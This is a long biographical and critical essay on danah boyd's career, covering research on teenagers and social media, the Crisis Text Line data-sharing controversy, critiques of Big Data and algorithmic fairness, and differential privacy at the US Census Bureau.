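# danah boyd: a career from computer science and teen social media to data and AI

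## How did a computer science student come to study teenagers online?

danah boyd (born 1977) is an American scholar of technology and society, a professor of communication at Cornell University and the founder of the research institute Data & Society. boyd became prominent through fieldwork on teenagers' use of social media and later turned to data, algorithms and AI. boyd writes the name in lowercase, partly for how it looks on the page and partly out of "political irritation at the importance of capitalization".

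Most of boyd's early work is ethnography, which means studying people in their own setting through long observation and interviews. In an interview with Rob Knies, published as *boyd* soon after the move to Microsoft Research in 2009, boyd justified the method by saying that lab tests cannot show what happens once a tool becomes a social phenomenon, so a researcher has to watch people repurpose it after its release. This argument depends on the idea that social media are sociotechnical, meaning that how they work depends on people, institutions and machines together. Technological determinism is the contrary belief that a technology by itself determines what happens to society. A determinist who sees unhappy teenagers holding phones will tend to blame the phones. boyd has argued for about two decades that much adult fear about teenagers online is a moral panic, meaning public alarm about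 a supposed threat that is out of proportion to the evidence.

### Depth cues at Brown, identity at MIT

At Brown University, boyd studied computer science under Andries van Dam, a pioneer of computer graphics. Van Dam and Leslie Welch, of Brown's psychology department, supervised boyd's honors thesis, according to MIT Media Lab's *About danah boyd*. In the thesis, *Depth Cues in Virtual Reality and Real World*, boyd (2000) asked whether individuals, and the sexes, differ in which visual cues they use to judge depth. If they do, a virtual reality system tuned to its designers' eyes may work badly for other people. The question grew out of accounts boyd recorded in 1999 from transgender people who reported that their vision changed during hormone treatment.

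The thesis compared two cues to depth. Shape from shading is judging an object's form from how light falls on it, and motion parallax is the way nearer parts of a scene seem to move faster than distant ones. Volunteers wore an eye patch, saw two cylinders side by side for half a second and picked the more curved one. In some trials one cue suggested more curvature and the other less, so the choice showed which cue the viewer relied on. *Understanding Differences in Depth Perception in Virtual Spaces*, by Beard, Hutson and colleagues, reported the pilot (Beard is an earlier surname of boyd's). Men chose according to the shading 32% of the time and women 55%. The study had only ten participants, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .233). If the sexes did not differ, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance nearly one time in four.

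The pilot was also flawed because volunteers could get the right answer without perceiving depth, by comparing the brightness of two spots or the speed of two dots. For the second experiment, boyd recruited ten men and ten women and varied brightness and speed at random to prevent this. The reference cylinder had a curvature of 30 on a scale from 5 to 55. Volunteers did much worse than in the pilot, and using motion alone, the average volunteer could tell another cylinder from the reference only if its curvature was about 11 or lower, or about 52 or higher. Answers in the conflict trials were too erratic for boyd to analyze individual differences, let alone establish one between the sexes.

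The thesis did reveal a problem with earlier research. boyd, who had built the displays, scored above average on motion in both directions, which suggested that practice matters. Vision studies often used their own authors or graduate students as subjects, and boyd concluded that their results might not apply to ordinary viewers. For the same reason, designers who have adapted to a system are poor judges of its faults.

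boyd's later descriptions of this work are bolder than its results. boyd's own biography page presents the thesis as a study of how the ranking of depth cues depends on levels of sex hormones, though the experiments measured nobody's hormones. boyd returned to the subject in the magazine Quartz in 2014, when Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus; Archinect's *Are virtual reality systems sexist?* summarized the article and called the research "in no way definitive". There is better evidence for a neighboring claim, that headsets make women sick more often. In *The virtual reality head-mounted display Oculus Rift induces motion sickness*, men and women fared alike in one game, while in another about 78% of women and 33% of men reported sickness. That is a finding about nausea, and it leaves the hypothesis about depth cues where boyd left it.

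At the MIT Media Lab, boyd joined the Sociable Media Group under Judith Donath, who designed interfaces for online communities. boyd's master's thesis, *Faceted Id/entity* (2002), is about how people present themselves, and draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea that social life is a kind of performance. boyd argues that a person has one coherent self but shows only a facet of it at a time, and reads the context to decide which. For example, people talk differently in church than in a pub. This becomes difficult when two contexts meet, as when someone introduces a parent to all their friends. The person can then behave in a way that is acceptable to everybody, or carry on as before and accept that some of the audience will get the wrong impression.

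Offline, people can usually see such a meeting coming and keep the groups apart. boyd argued that the architecture of the internet takes this control away, because text is easy to copy and systems archive conversation by default. The word "chatroom" is misleading because talk in a real room usually leaves no record. boyd's main example was Usenet, a system of discussion groups. In the 1980s, its users mostly worked at universities or companies and assumed their readers were people like themselves. Someone using a search engine years later could search for a name and see that person's messages from every group at once, without the threads that had made them understandable. The thesis calls this "collapsed contexts".

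Still thinking as an engineer, boyd proposed better tools as the remedy. Social Network Fragments, built with Jeff Potter, mapped a user's social circles from their email. SecureId was a prototype for sorting one's identity into facets and controlling who could see each. boyd called the applications "embryonic" and said that they exposed weaknesses in the field rather than solving anything. In the research that followed, boyd mostly gave up building tools and studied how people coped without them.

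### Friendster, MySpace and networked publics

After MIT, boyd left academia for a time to work with V-Day, an organization that campaigns against violence against women. In December 2002 a friend mentioned Friendster, a new site where users publicly displayed their friends. boyd had kept a blog since 1997 and began tracking Friendster there in February 2003, four months before what boyd considers the first proper press article about the site. People in Silicon Valley found the blog and started sending boyd data. boyd told Knies that it had not felt like a research project. But it provided a live example of the MIT idea, because gay men, technology enthusiasts and Burning Man fans had each taken to Friendster and then discovered one another there.

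boyd then tried to get away from the subject. "I was done with social network sites; I was going to go study teenagers," is how boyd put it to Knies. Then the teenagers joined MySpace. So the turn to teenagers was deliberate, and the return to social media was largely an accident of timing.

The study became a doctorate at the School of Information of the University of California, Berkeley. Peter Lyman advised it until his death in 2007, and the anthropologist Mizuko Ito also supervised it. boyd's fieldwork was part of a three-year project on young people and digital media that Ito led with MacArthur Foundation funding, which combined interviews, focus groups, observation and document analysis. For the dissertation, *Taken Out of Context* (2008), boyd spent two and a half years doing ethnography among American teenagers to learn how they used MySpace and Facebook to present themselves, keep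 up with friends and deal with adults. Being on these sites mattered a great deal to the teenagers, and *Why Youth (Heart) Social Network Sites* (boyd, 2007) opened with an 18-year-old who had told her mother, "If you're not on MySpace, you don't exist".

The central concept is the networked public, boyd's term for both the space that networked technology creates and the group of people who imagine themselves together in it. A park or a mall is also a public, but four properties distinguish networked publics.

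- Persistence: what people say stays on record.
- Replicability: anyone can copy an expression and paste it elsewhere, and nobody can tell the copy from the original.
- Searchability: others can find the expression, or the person, with a query.
- Scale: a remark can reach a vast audience, though most remarks never do.

Three dynamics result. Audiences become invisible, because writers cannot know who is reading now or who will read in ten years and have to write for an imagined audience. Separate social contexts collapse into one another, and the line between public and private blurs.

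One post shows how these work together. In *It's Complicated* (2014), boyd describes Carmen, a 17-year-old in Boston who had just broken up with her boyfriend. Carmen wanted sympathy from her friends on Facebook, but her mother was on Facebook too and tended to overreact, so Carmen posted lyrics from "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life". Her mother thought she was happy and said so in a comment. Her close friends, who had recently watched *Monty Python's Life of Brian* with her, knew that the song accompanies a crucifixion and texted to ask what was wrong.

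Facebook keeps posts, so the line would still be there after Carmen's heartbreak had passed. A classmate could have copied it elsewhere without any mention of the breakup, or found it by searching for her name. It could have spread far beyond the people she knew. She could not see who was reading, so she wrote for the readers she could imagine, family and friends, to whom she would normally have said different things. She left the line public but hid its meaning from some of them. This was a neater solution than either of the two in the MIT thesis, and boyd found that teenagers were inventing such solutions themselves.

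This situation later became known as "context collapse." boyd had written "collapsed contexts" since 2002, and "context collapse" seems to have entered boyd's published work in *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately*, a study with Marwick of how Twitter users picture and manage their audiences. boyd does not claim sole credit. The anthropologist Michael Wesch used the phrase in a 2009 article about YouTube, and boyd traces the idea to Joshua Meyrowitz, whose book *No Sense of Place* described how electronic media merge audiences.

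### The split between MySpace and Facebook

Around 2007 boyd noticed that teenagers were dividing between MySpace and Facebook. Facebook had begun at Harvard and spread through colleges before it opened to high schools, and the teenagers who moved there were more often white, better off and bound for college. Those who stayed on MySpace were more often Black, Latino or working class. boyd described this split first in a blog essay and then in a book chapter, *White Flight in Networked Publics?* (2011). The chapter's most telling evidence is how teenagers talked about the sites. When a white 14-year-old called Kat was asked why her friends were leaving MySpace, she first said that it was old and boring. Then, visibly uncomfortable, she added that it was now "more like ghetto or whatever".

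People befriend others like themselves, and a social site is worth joining only if one's friends are there, so a small early difference in who tries Facebook grows as more groups of friends join. This can happen without a plan or even much prejudice. Parents who feared MySpace added to the difference.

Ethnography can show how teenagers understood MySpace and Facebook but not what share of them used each, and boyd's blog essay contained no counts. The sociologist Eszter Hargittai provided independent support in *Whose Space?* (2007), a survey of about a thousand first-year students at one Chicago university. Hispanic students there were more likely than white students to use MySpace and less likely to use Facebook, and parents' education also predicted the choice. The pattern was therefore real in at least one measured population, but it was a tendency, and many young people had accounts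 on both sites. The comparison with white flight, the departure of white residents from American cities, is looser because leaving MySpace took no tax money from the people who stayed. The narrower conclusion boyd gave Knies, that social media "mirrors and magnifies" inequality, seems safe, and boyd drew it when many people still expected the internet to reduce it.

### Teenage life and teenage mental health

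By 2014 boyd had helped run a child-safety task force at Harvard and was well established at Microsoft Research. *It's Complicated*, published that year, drew on years of observation and 166 interviews conducted with teenagers between 2007 and 2010. In it, boyd argues that adults misread what teenagers do online. Adults see addiction, but boyd had already told Knies that teenagers are, if anything, "addicted to their friends". Adults also imagine teenagers talking to strangers, when most are talking to people from school, church or summer camp.

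boyd also offers an explanation for all the hours online, and it starts with adults. Wealthier teenagers have crowded schedules and depend on their parents for lifts. Poorer ones see their friends in person more often, but may live many miles from classmates, and curfew and loitering laws push the young out of public places. Social media gave them back somewhere to gather. What looks to an outsider like empty chatter is how they learn to handle status and friendship. None of this makes the internet safe, and boyd does not say that it does. Bullying and misery occur there, more visibly than before, and boyd would have adults treat what they see as information about a child's life.

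A decade later, the opposite view had become the popular one. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media "rewired" childhood between 2010 and 2015 by cutting into sleep, attention and time with friends, and that this was a major cause of the steep rise in adolescent depression and anxiety. The timing fits, but many other things changed in those years. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that researchers looking for large effects had mostly found small or mixed associations, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more.

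*Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, provides some causal evidence. The three economists used the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different dates between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened modestly on average where it arrived, and the economists say the likely reason is that students compared themselves unfavorably with their peers. The study covered college students, so its result does not apply directly to 14-year-olds. It is still awkward for boyd, because people on early Facebook mainly looked at others they knew.

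boyd's reply has been about diagnosis and remedy more than about effect sizes. In a 2024 blog post, *Struggling with a Moral Panic Once Again*, boyd accepted that many young people are in distress and objected to the belief that removing technology from their lives will relieve it. The panic, on this view, draws attention away from the help that vulnerable young people need. With the legal scholar María Angel, boyd took the argument to legislation in *Techno-Legal Solutionism* (2024). Their target was a family of American proposals, among them the Kids Online Safety Act, that would oblige platforms to design their products so as to prevent harms such as depression and eating disorders. Angel and boyd call this techno-legal solutionism: the law orders a technical fix for a social problem. It is technological determinism in statutory form, since it assumes that design causes the harm and that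 design can therefore remove it. A company can change a feed or a default setting. It cannot design away a cruel classmate or a shortage of therapists.

This is a good objection to laws that hold companies responsible for outcomes they do not control. It is weaker against limited rules, such as rules on notifications at night, which can be justified even if design is only part of the cause. boyd's fieldwork cannot settle the dispute with Haidt, because the interviews for *It's Complicated* ended in 2010, just as the period that Haidt blames was beginning.

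### From social to parasocial media

boyd has since argued that the thing those interviews were about is gone. The journal *Social Media + Society* asked for an anniversary reflection, and boyd (2026), in *Where Has Social Media Gone?*, explained what prompted the answer: current students have never known social media without recommended content and endless feeds, or a time when people went there to share with friends. In the resulting essay, *Social Media Is Now Parasocial Media* (2026), boyd argues that "the very essence of social media has changed". Users now scroll far more than they post, and much of what they see is strategic production that an algorithm has selected. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided one, in which a person follows somebody, typically a celebrity, who does not know that the follower exists.

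In an interview that Downes quotes, boyd said that in 2006 most people who logged in to MySpace or Facebook posted regularly, because they were making a place to enjoy each other's company. In 2026, a very small subset of users publishes the content on the major sites. The essay blames the business model. In a passage that Sippey's *Social Media is Now Parasocial Media* (2026) reproduced, boyd observes that a person can still write something for fifteen friends, but the friends may never see it because the platforms reward those who learn to work the algorithm. In response, Elezea's *Social Media Is Now Parasocial Media* (2026) wished for the return of Path, a network that capped the number of friends a user could have. Path closed in 2018, which suggests that a sociable design is not enough to keep a company in business.

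Other fieldwork supports the description, though it points to a somewhat different cause. Sarmiento (2024) found that a large proportion of participants in one study no longer posted publicly, or at all, and had empty profiles on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Twitter. Sarmiento attributes this to context collapse, because people found it harder to know whom they were addressing as platforms turned into public broadcasting. If that is right, the problem that boyd described in 2002 helped to stop ordinary people from posting publicly, and the algorithms filled the space with professionals. The two explanations are compatible, and neither study measures how much each contributed.

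The change also affects the debate about mental health. boyd defended teenagers' time online on the grounds that they mostly used it to see their friends. By boyd's own account, the large platforms now offer much less of that, so the defense does not automatically cover a 14-year-old watching strangers' videos in 2026. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *From Social to Parasocial Media* already applies this distinction to youth safety advice, with a question for readers about whether they last went online to be social or only to watch people they have never met.

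## What did boyd do at Harvard, Microsoft Research and Data & Society?

While boyd was finishing a Berkeley dissertation on teenagers' use of social network sites, US state attorneys general were pressing MySpace over adults who used it to look for children. boyd had been a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society (now the Berkman Klein Center) since 2007, and the center soon became involved in the dispute.

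### The child-safety task force

In January 2008, MySpace reached an agreement with the attorneys general and promised, The Newtown Bee reported, to set up a task force that would develop age and identity checks for social networking sites. The two sides had largely chosen a remedy before anyone studied the problem. The Internet Safety Technical Task Force started work in February with 29 members, according to the Berkman Center's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report on Enhancing Child Safety*. They included MySpace, Facebook, Google, child-safety groups and firms such as IDology that sold identity checks. The law professor John Palfrey chaired the task force. boyd was one of two co-directors and also chaired the board of researchers who reviewed the evidence on risk.

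That board reviewed existing American research rather than gathering new data, reasoning that nobody could judge a safety tool without knowing what children needed protection from. According to the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008), bullying and harassment, mostly by other minors, were the most frequent threats to minors both online and offline. In the police cases that researchers had studied, the victims were typically teenagers past puberty who knew they were going to meet an adult man for sex. That is still a crime, but warning children about strangers who lie about their age does little to prevent it. A child's psychological makeup and family circumstances predicted risk better than which sites the child used.

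A second board examined 40 products that vendors submitted. It was cautiously optimistic about them, though nearly all raised privacy or security problems. Tools that cost money or needed an attentive parent might also miss the children in most danger. The task force advised the attorneys general not to endorse any one technology and asked for more money for schools, police and social services.

Two attorneys general publicly attacked the report. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, a leader of the group that had commissioned it, said it relied on outdated research. Lewis (2009) called the report remarkably thorough in *The Battle over Child Safety on the Internet* and challenged Blumenthal to produce better evidence. Henry McMaster of South Carolina called the findings "as disturbing as they are wrong", according to *Study blasted for downplaying online threats to children*. McMaster then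 pulled his state out of the working group and cited evidence from its own Internet Predator Task Force.

Blumenthal was right that much of the research on police cases predated social network sites, and the task force had already acknowledged this in its report and called for new studies of what sex offenders did there. McMaster's evidence is weaker than it sounds, because police cases prove only that some adults pursue children online, which the task force never denied. They cannot show how common this is compared with bullying, or whether an age check would have stopped it.

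### Free rein at Microsoft Research

boyd joined Microsoft Research New England, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in January 2009, just as the report came out. News of the hire had appeared the previous September, while the task force was still at work, and Microsoft was one of its members. This is awkward, because technology companies had good reason to like a report that located most of the danger outside their products. But boyd's board was summarizing other people's research, and a skeptic could go and read it.

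boyd told Knies how the hiring came about. boyd had admired Microsoft's researchers since college but refused to move to Seattle because of the gray weather. Then Linda Stone, a former executive at the lab, more or less ordered boyd to dinner. The other guests were Jennifer Chayes, who ran the new lab in New England, and Christian Borgs, the deputy. boyd and Chayes took to each other at once, and Chayes said that they would find a way to make it work.

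The main attraction was the freedom to choose what to study, and boyd was soon looking at status updates, the subject of the Twitter study with Marwick. boyd found three interns for the first summer and began bringing in consulting researchers. The lab's social scientists, an unusual group for a corporate lab led by mathematicians, became known as the Social Media Collective. They included Nancy Baym, Kate Crawford, Tarleton Gillespie and Mary Gray.

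boyd rose to partner researcher, a senior rank, and the freedom seems to have been real: the job later left room for four years of fieldwork inside the US Census Bureau, a subject with no obvious product in it. But it rested on the goodwill of managers, since a company researcher has no tenure.

The end of boyd's job at Microsoft is harder to date than the start because outdated biographies are still in circulation. *A Sociology of Dragons* (boyd and Doyuran, 2025) contains a conversation from November 2024 in which boyd spoke of a future move to Cornell. The biography published with it in June 2025 still listed boyd at Microsoft. The profile on Data & Society's website names Cornell in its heading but Microsoft in its text. Most likely, boyd left Microsoft around the time of the move to Cornell, and the profile's text is out of date.

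### Data & Society

boyd founded Data & Society, a research institute in New York, while working for Microsoft. Many accounts date it to 2014, when it opened, but boyd's service on its board began in 2013, according to Data & Society's *danah boyd*. Both dates are right, one for the organization and the other for its public life.

Data & Society was meant partly to study how "big data" was affecting society and partly to give researchers in the humanities and social sciences a place to work. Universities train far more of them than they have posts for. Computer scientists who leave academia can go to industry, and policy specialists can go to think tanks, but boyd saw few places for someone who wanted to spend a year or two on interviews and observation.

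*Alternative Influence* (2018), by Rebecca Lewis, is one of the institute's best-known reports. Lewis mapped how about 65 political commentators appeared as guests on one another's shows across 81 YouTube channels. The appearances connected mainstream conservatives and libertarians to open white nationalists, so a viewer who started with a fairly conventional host could encounter much more extreme ones through friendly conversations. The report is good evidence that these connections existed, but it did not measure how many viewers followed them or whether those who did changed their minds.

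boyd now ranks such publications below something less visible. What the institute did best, boyd told Doyuran, was host gatherings and build communities, and boyd calls that network the project's legacy. This is difficult to check from outside. It does fit boyd's view of universities, where students gain more from the people they meet in a class than from what the professor teaches.

Funding was a problem for Data & Society throughout. boyd says there has "never been a funding model" for this work. The institute depends on soft money, meaning grants and gifts that staff must keep raising, and boyd found the fundraising exhausting. Microsoft was among the founding donors. boyd says companies were much more willing than foundations to take a chance on in-depth research, and regrets that the institute can no longer pay for as much of it as it did when taking corporate money was still respectable.

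I find it easy to see why an ethnographer would say so.

Foundations usually fund projects with a defined topic and a promised result, and researchers doing open-ended fieldwork cannot promise a result. But the institute was studying the industry that helped fund it, and its president drew a Microsoft salary. Donors seldom need to suppress a report. Researchers are more likely to stop proposing questions that would annoy donors, and outsiders would have no evidence of it. *Alternative Influence* does not settle the matter, because it criticizes YouTube, which belongs to Microsoft's rival Google, and a study that closely scrutinized Microsoft would be a better test.

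boyd handed over in stages. Janet Haven took over the running of the institute as executive director in 2018, while boyd stayed on as president of the board until 2022. boyd left the board in 2023 and remains an adviser.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

A shortage of money also led to the most damaging episode of boyd's career. Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose trained volunteers answer text messages at any hour from people in distress, some of them suicidal. boyd was a founding board member, recruited for knowledge of technology and youth culture, and oversaw the nonprofit's work with researchers.

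boyd (2022), in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, describes how the uses of the messages widened. The service had to store them so that one counselor could take over from another. Then it used old conversations to train new counselors, and analyzed incoming texts so that those in most physical danger got an answer first. After that came outside researchers, who worked under contract on transcripts from which the service had removed identifying details. Texters could have their data deleted by sending a codeword, but counselors gave it only to those who asked.

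boyd knew that hardly anyone in a crisis reads terms of service, and wrote flatly that accepting them is not consent. The justification was that one person's messages could help the next person. boyd went so far as to say that it would have been unethical not to train counselors on them. There was a limit, though: when the board discussed automating some conversations, boyd refused.

After volunteers said that their training helped them at work, Nancy Lublin, the founder and chief executive, proposed selling something similar to employers. The board allowed Lublin to start a separate for-profit company, Loris.ai. Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, dates the company's creation to November 16, 2017, and its license to use the transcripts to January 10, 2018. Reierson, a former volunteer who campaigns for reform of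 the service, also found that until 2017 the service used its website to promise researchers and the public "no commercial use. Never ever ever."

According to its announcement at the time, *What is Loris.ai?*, Crisis Text Line owned most of Loris. The two shared a chief executive, and Crisis Text Line kept the right to a seat on Loris's board. Politico found that Loris had pledged Crisis Text Line a share of its revenue, Silicon Republic reported. In return, Loris got controlled access to scrubbed transcripts under an agreement that boyd says followed the one for researchers. Crisis Text Line's board rejected any plan that gave Loris full access to its systems.

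Within about a year, Loris had turned from empathy training to software that reads customer-service chats and suggests replies. Mashable's *How Crisis Text Line’s former for-profit arm went from ‘empathy training’* (2022) traced the change using archived web pages and a former employee's account. It is unclear how much the crisis messages contributed to the software. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reported that Loris advertised its AI as drawing on an analysis of nearly 200 million messages. But the company told Mashable that it had used only the counselors' techniques and choice of words, and the former employee could not recall the data helping much. According to Politico, Loris had paid Crisis Text Line about $21,000 for office space and no share of revenue.

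Politico published its investigation on January 28, 2022. Crisis Text Line at first defended the arrangement, saying it had always been public and the data were anonymous. Privacy experts answered that anonymized records can sometimes be traced back to people, and doubted that anyone in a crisis could give meaningful consent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022), which boyd has advised, wrote that the arrangement crossed an ethical line however well the data were anonymized. In 2018, EPIC had praised the service's care with data, but nobody had told it about Loris.

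On January 31, Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, asked Crisis Text Line to stop sharing data with Loris, and it stopped that evening, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* announced that the sharing had ended and that the nonprofit had asked Loris to delete the data it had received. It added that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020.

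boyd's long account appeared within a day. Some directors had supported Loris as a possible source of income. boyd voted for it for another reason, hoping that if more people learned the counselors' skills, fewer would need a crisis line. The decision "weighed heavily", and boyd would not make it again. In June 2020 employees brought the board grave complaints about how the organization was run, and boyd became chair until the following January. boyd oversaw audits of data governance, ethics and bias, but put staff concerns ahead of the Loris contract. The board froze the agreement, planning to reconsider it in 2022 under a new chief executive.

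By boyd's account, Lublin proposed Loris, the board approved it, and boyd argued against some of the proposals before voting in favor. This does not support the online claim that boyd helped broker a covert agreement. Reports by the BBC, Silicon Republic and Popular Science, all of which draw on Politico, do not describe boyd as a go-between either. But boyd did more than cast a vote, having designed the research safeguards on which the Loris agreement was modeled. "Covert" is also too strong, since the nonprofit announced Loris in 2018 and Loris boasted of the connection. Still, few texters can have known about it, and according to Reierson, a member of the service's data ethics committee said the committee had not been told.

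boyd's account leaves out something important. It describes Loris as a training company and never mentions the turn to customer service, although that turn removed boyd's stated reason for voting yes. The nonprofit had the means to notice, because it owned most of Loris and Lublin ran both. When Loris later asked Lublin to leave its board, Crisis Text Line chose not to send a replacement.

The episode is also hard to reconcile with boyd's earlier research. Texters in crisis wrote to one counselor, and their words reached an audience they had no reason to imagine, which is very close to what boyd had been warning about since the MIT thesis. Yet boyd was willing to use such data. Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* reports that in February 2020, while the agreement was still in force, boyd urged the Federal Communications Commission not to create a separate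 government text line, partly because two services would split up the data.

Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, defends sharing anonymous data with academic researchers, whose universities have boards to review the risks. On this view, the main mistake was perhaps to promise that no company would ever get the data and then to assume that people who accepted research would also accept commercial use. That seems largely right. boyd's safeguards dealt mainly with whether anyone could identify a texter, and even if they worked perfectly, that would not mean texters had agreed to let their data be used to sell customer-service software.

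## How did boyd's research turn to data and algorithms?

In 2012, ten years before the Loris affair became public, boyd and Kate Crawford, a colleague at Microsoft Research, argued in *Critical Questions for Big Data* that having access to people's data does not make it ethical to use them. They had presented an earlier version, *Six Provocations for Big Data*, at a symposium in Oxford in 2011. With this work, boyd turned from studying the people who post things online to studying the researchers and companies who collect the posts.

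According to boyd and Crawford, Big Data was new because datasets had become easier to search and combine, and because people believed that large ones gave objective access to truths nobody could reach before. Chris Anderson, the editor of Wired, had written in 2008 that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". Size mattered less to boyd and Crawford, who pointed out that census data were bigger than some of the Twitter collections people were calling Big Data.

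boyd and Crawford argued that data analysis requires human judgment, because somebody has to decide what to count and what to remove, and then interpret the result. A large dataset also contains meaningless patterns. One analyst found a strong correlation between the S&P 500 stock index and butter production in Bangladesh.

A large sample can also be skewed. Most researchers who studied Twitter worked from feeds of roughly 10% or 1% of public tweets, and did not know how the company chose those tweets. Accounts also did not match people one to one, because some people had several accounts and some accounts were bots. Twitter said that 40% of its active users signed in only to read. Researchers could therefore get very precise results from a hundred million tweets without knowing which population the results described.

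Data also lose meaning out of context, which is close to what boyd had found among teenagers. Phone records may show that a worker spends more time with colleagues than with a spouse, but not that the colleagues matter more. As an example of an ethical problem, boyd and Crawford cited a Harvard group that began collecting the Facebook profiles of 1,700 students in 2006 and released them as anonymous data. Other researchers then found that they could de-anonymize parts of the dataset. Lastly, boyd and Crawford objected that companies like the one they both worked for decide who sees their data, so researchers who depend on those companies may avoid awkward questions.

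Survey statisticians already knew most of this, and a properly documented random sample would answer much of the complaint about Twitter. The essay mattered because many of the people rushing into the field were not survey statisticians. Foreign Policy put boyd on its 2012 list of leading global thinkers for showing that bigger data are not necessarily better, and the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, blogging as mathbabe (2014), chose the essay as the first reading for a class. Technology Review had already included boyd on its 2010 list of young innovators, and the World Economic Forum had named boyd a Young Global Leader in 2011. boyd also taught as a visiting professor in New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program.

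### One risk score, five traps

By the late 2010s, courts and employers were using machine learning, software that finds patterns in past cases, to help make decisions about people. A new field of computer science was trying to make such software fair. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that the field was looking for fairness in the wrong place. The five co-authors, who included computer scientists, a lawyer and a sociologist, considered themselves part of that field.

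Programmers learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. This practice, called abstraction, is essential to computer science. An abstraction trap is the error of leaving out the social setting that determines how the system works. The main example is a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. A judge sees the score before deciding whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention until trial.

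The framing trap is modeling only part of the system that has to be fair. Suppose a risk score flags 20 of every 100 Black defendants and 20 of every 100 white defendants for detention. The judge then releases 10 of the 20 flagged white defendants but only 2 of the 20 flagged Black defendants. The court detains 18 of every 100 Black defendants and 10 of every 100 white defendants, even though the score flagged both groups at the same rate.

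Including the judge in the model helps, but leads to the portability trap, reusing a tool in a setting it does not fit. Programmers value code that works anywhere, but a score adjusted to one county's judges and bail practices may mislead the court in the next county, let alone an employer screening job applicants.

The formalism trap is the assumption that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. Journalists at ProPublica criticized a score called COMPAS because its error rates differed by race. Northpointe, its maker, answered that it was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group would miss court, and 20 of 100 in another. The score flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 80% of the flags in each group are correct. Among the people who would have turned up, however, it wrongly flags 10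 of 50 (20%) in the first group and 4 of 80 (5%) in the second. The conflict between these standards can be proved mathematically, but the choice between them is not a mathematical question. Fairness also depends on how a decision is made. Firing a person because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same.

People change their behavior once the score is in use, and designers who fail to allow for this fall into the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a number that looks rigorous, or resent it. Defendants filling in a questionnaire may lie about how many of their friends have been arrested. A county may adopt the score to empty its jail and then, after an election, use it to keep people in.

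Designers fall into the solutionism trap when they don't ask whether the technology is needed. If the aim is to detain fewer people before trial, a court could release everyone charged with a nonviolent offense by default. Designers who start with a risk score don't consider that option.

Selbst and colleagues therefore recommend going through the traps in reverse, starting with whether to build anything. If designers do go ahead, they should pilot the tool to see how judges respond, give defense lawyers a way to contest a score, and state where the tool should not be used.

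This is sensible advice, but hard to follow. A designer needs to know how much of the setting to include, and the closest thing to a rule is to include at least one social element along with the technical ones. Including one judge would satisfy that rule, even though police and prosecutors also shape the data. Bringing in other experts does not remove the difficulty, because passing information between disciplines necessarily involves abstraction (de Troya et al., 2025). The advice to hold back also carries a risk, because a court without a score still relies on judges, who may be biased. Selbst and colleagues accept this and want designers to compare a score with the existing human process, but when there is little evidence, that comparison may not show which is better.

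The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave boyd one of its annual awards that September. The director of the MIT Media Lab, from which boyd had graduated, had just resigned over the lab's ties to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. boyd spoke about this in the acceptance speech, admitted benefiting from the generosity of men who tolerated and enabled abusers, and called on people in technology to face what they had excused.

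### Inside the Census Bureau

boyd did fieldwork at the US Census Bureau to study why people accept some datasets as fact if every dataset depends on human choices. The census, held every ten years, determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives and helps direct federal money, so many people have a reason to dispute it. The fieldwork coincided with the 2020 census and a bitter fight over privacy.

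The law forbids the bureau to publish anything that identifies a person, and its staff swear a lifetime oath of confidentiality. They have reason to take it seriously, since the government used census data to help intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. In 2003, computer scientists proved that someone with enough published statistics about a database can reconstruct the individual records, and the bureau publishes billions of statistics. If a block has three residents, a table of their average age leaves many possibilities open, but each further table rules some out.

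Differential privacy, which four cryptographers devised in 2006, limits this leakage by adding random noise. Let M be the procedure that produces the published figures, D the real data, and D′ the same data with one person added or removed. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here Pr means probability and e is about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon), called the privacy-loss budget, sets how strong the protection is. When ε is small, each result is almost as likely with any one person's data as without it, so the results reveal little about that person.

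In this example, a block has three Asian residents and ε is 1. A standard procedure adds a random whole number, most often zero, to the count. The table compares the probability of each published count with its probability if one of the three lived elsewhere.

| Published count | Chance if the true count is 3 | Chance if the true count is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 46% |
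| 3 | 46% | 17% |
| 4 | 17% | 6% |
| 5 | 6% | 2% |

The published count is about 2.7 times as likely to be 3 if the third person lives there, which is exactly the limit e^ε when ε is 1. A snoop gets a hint but no proof. If ε were 0.1, the published count would be correct only about 5% of the time. The loss of accuracy mainly affects small places. With ε at 1, the typical error is more than one person in a block of three, but over a thousand such blocks the errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 43 people in 3,000.

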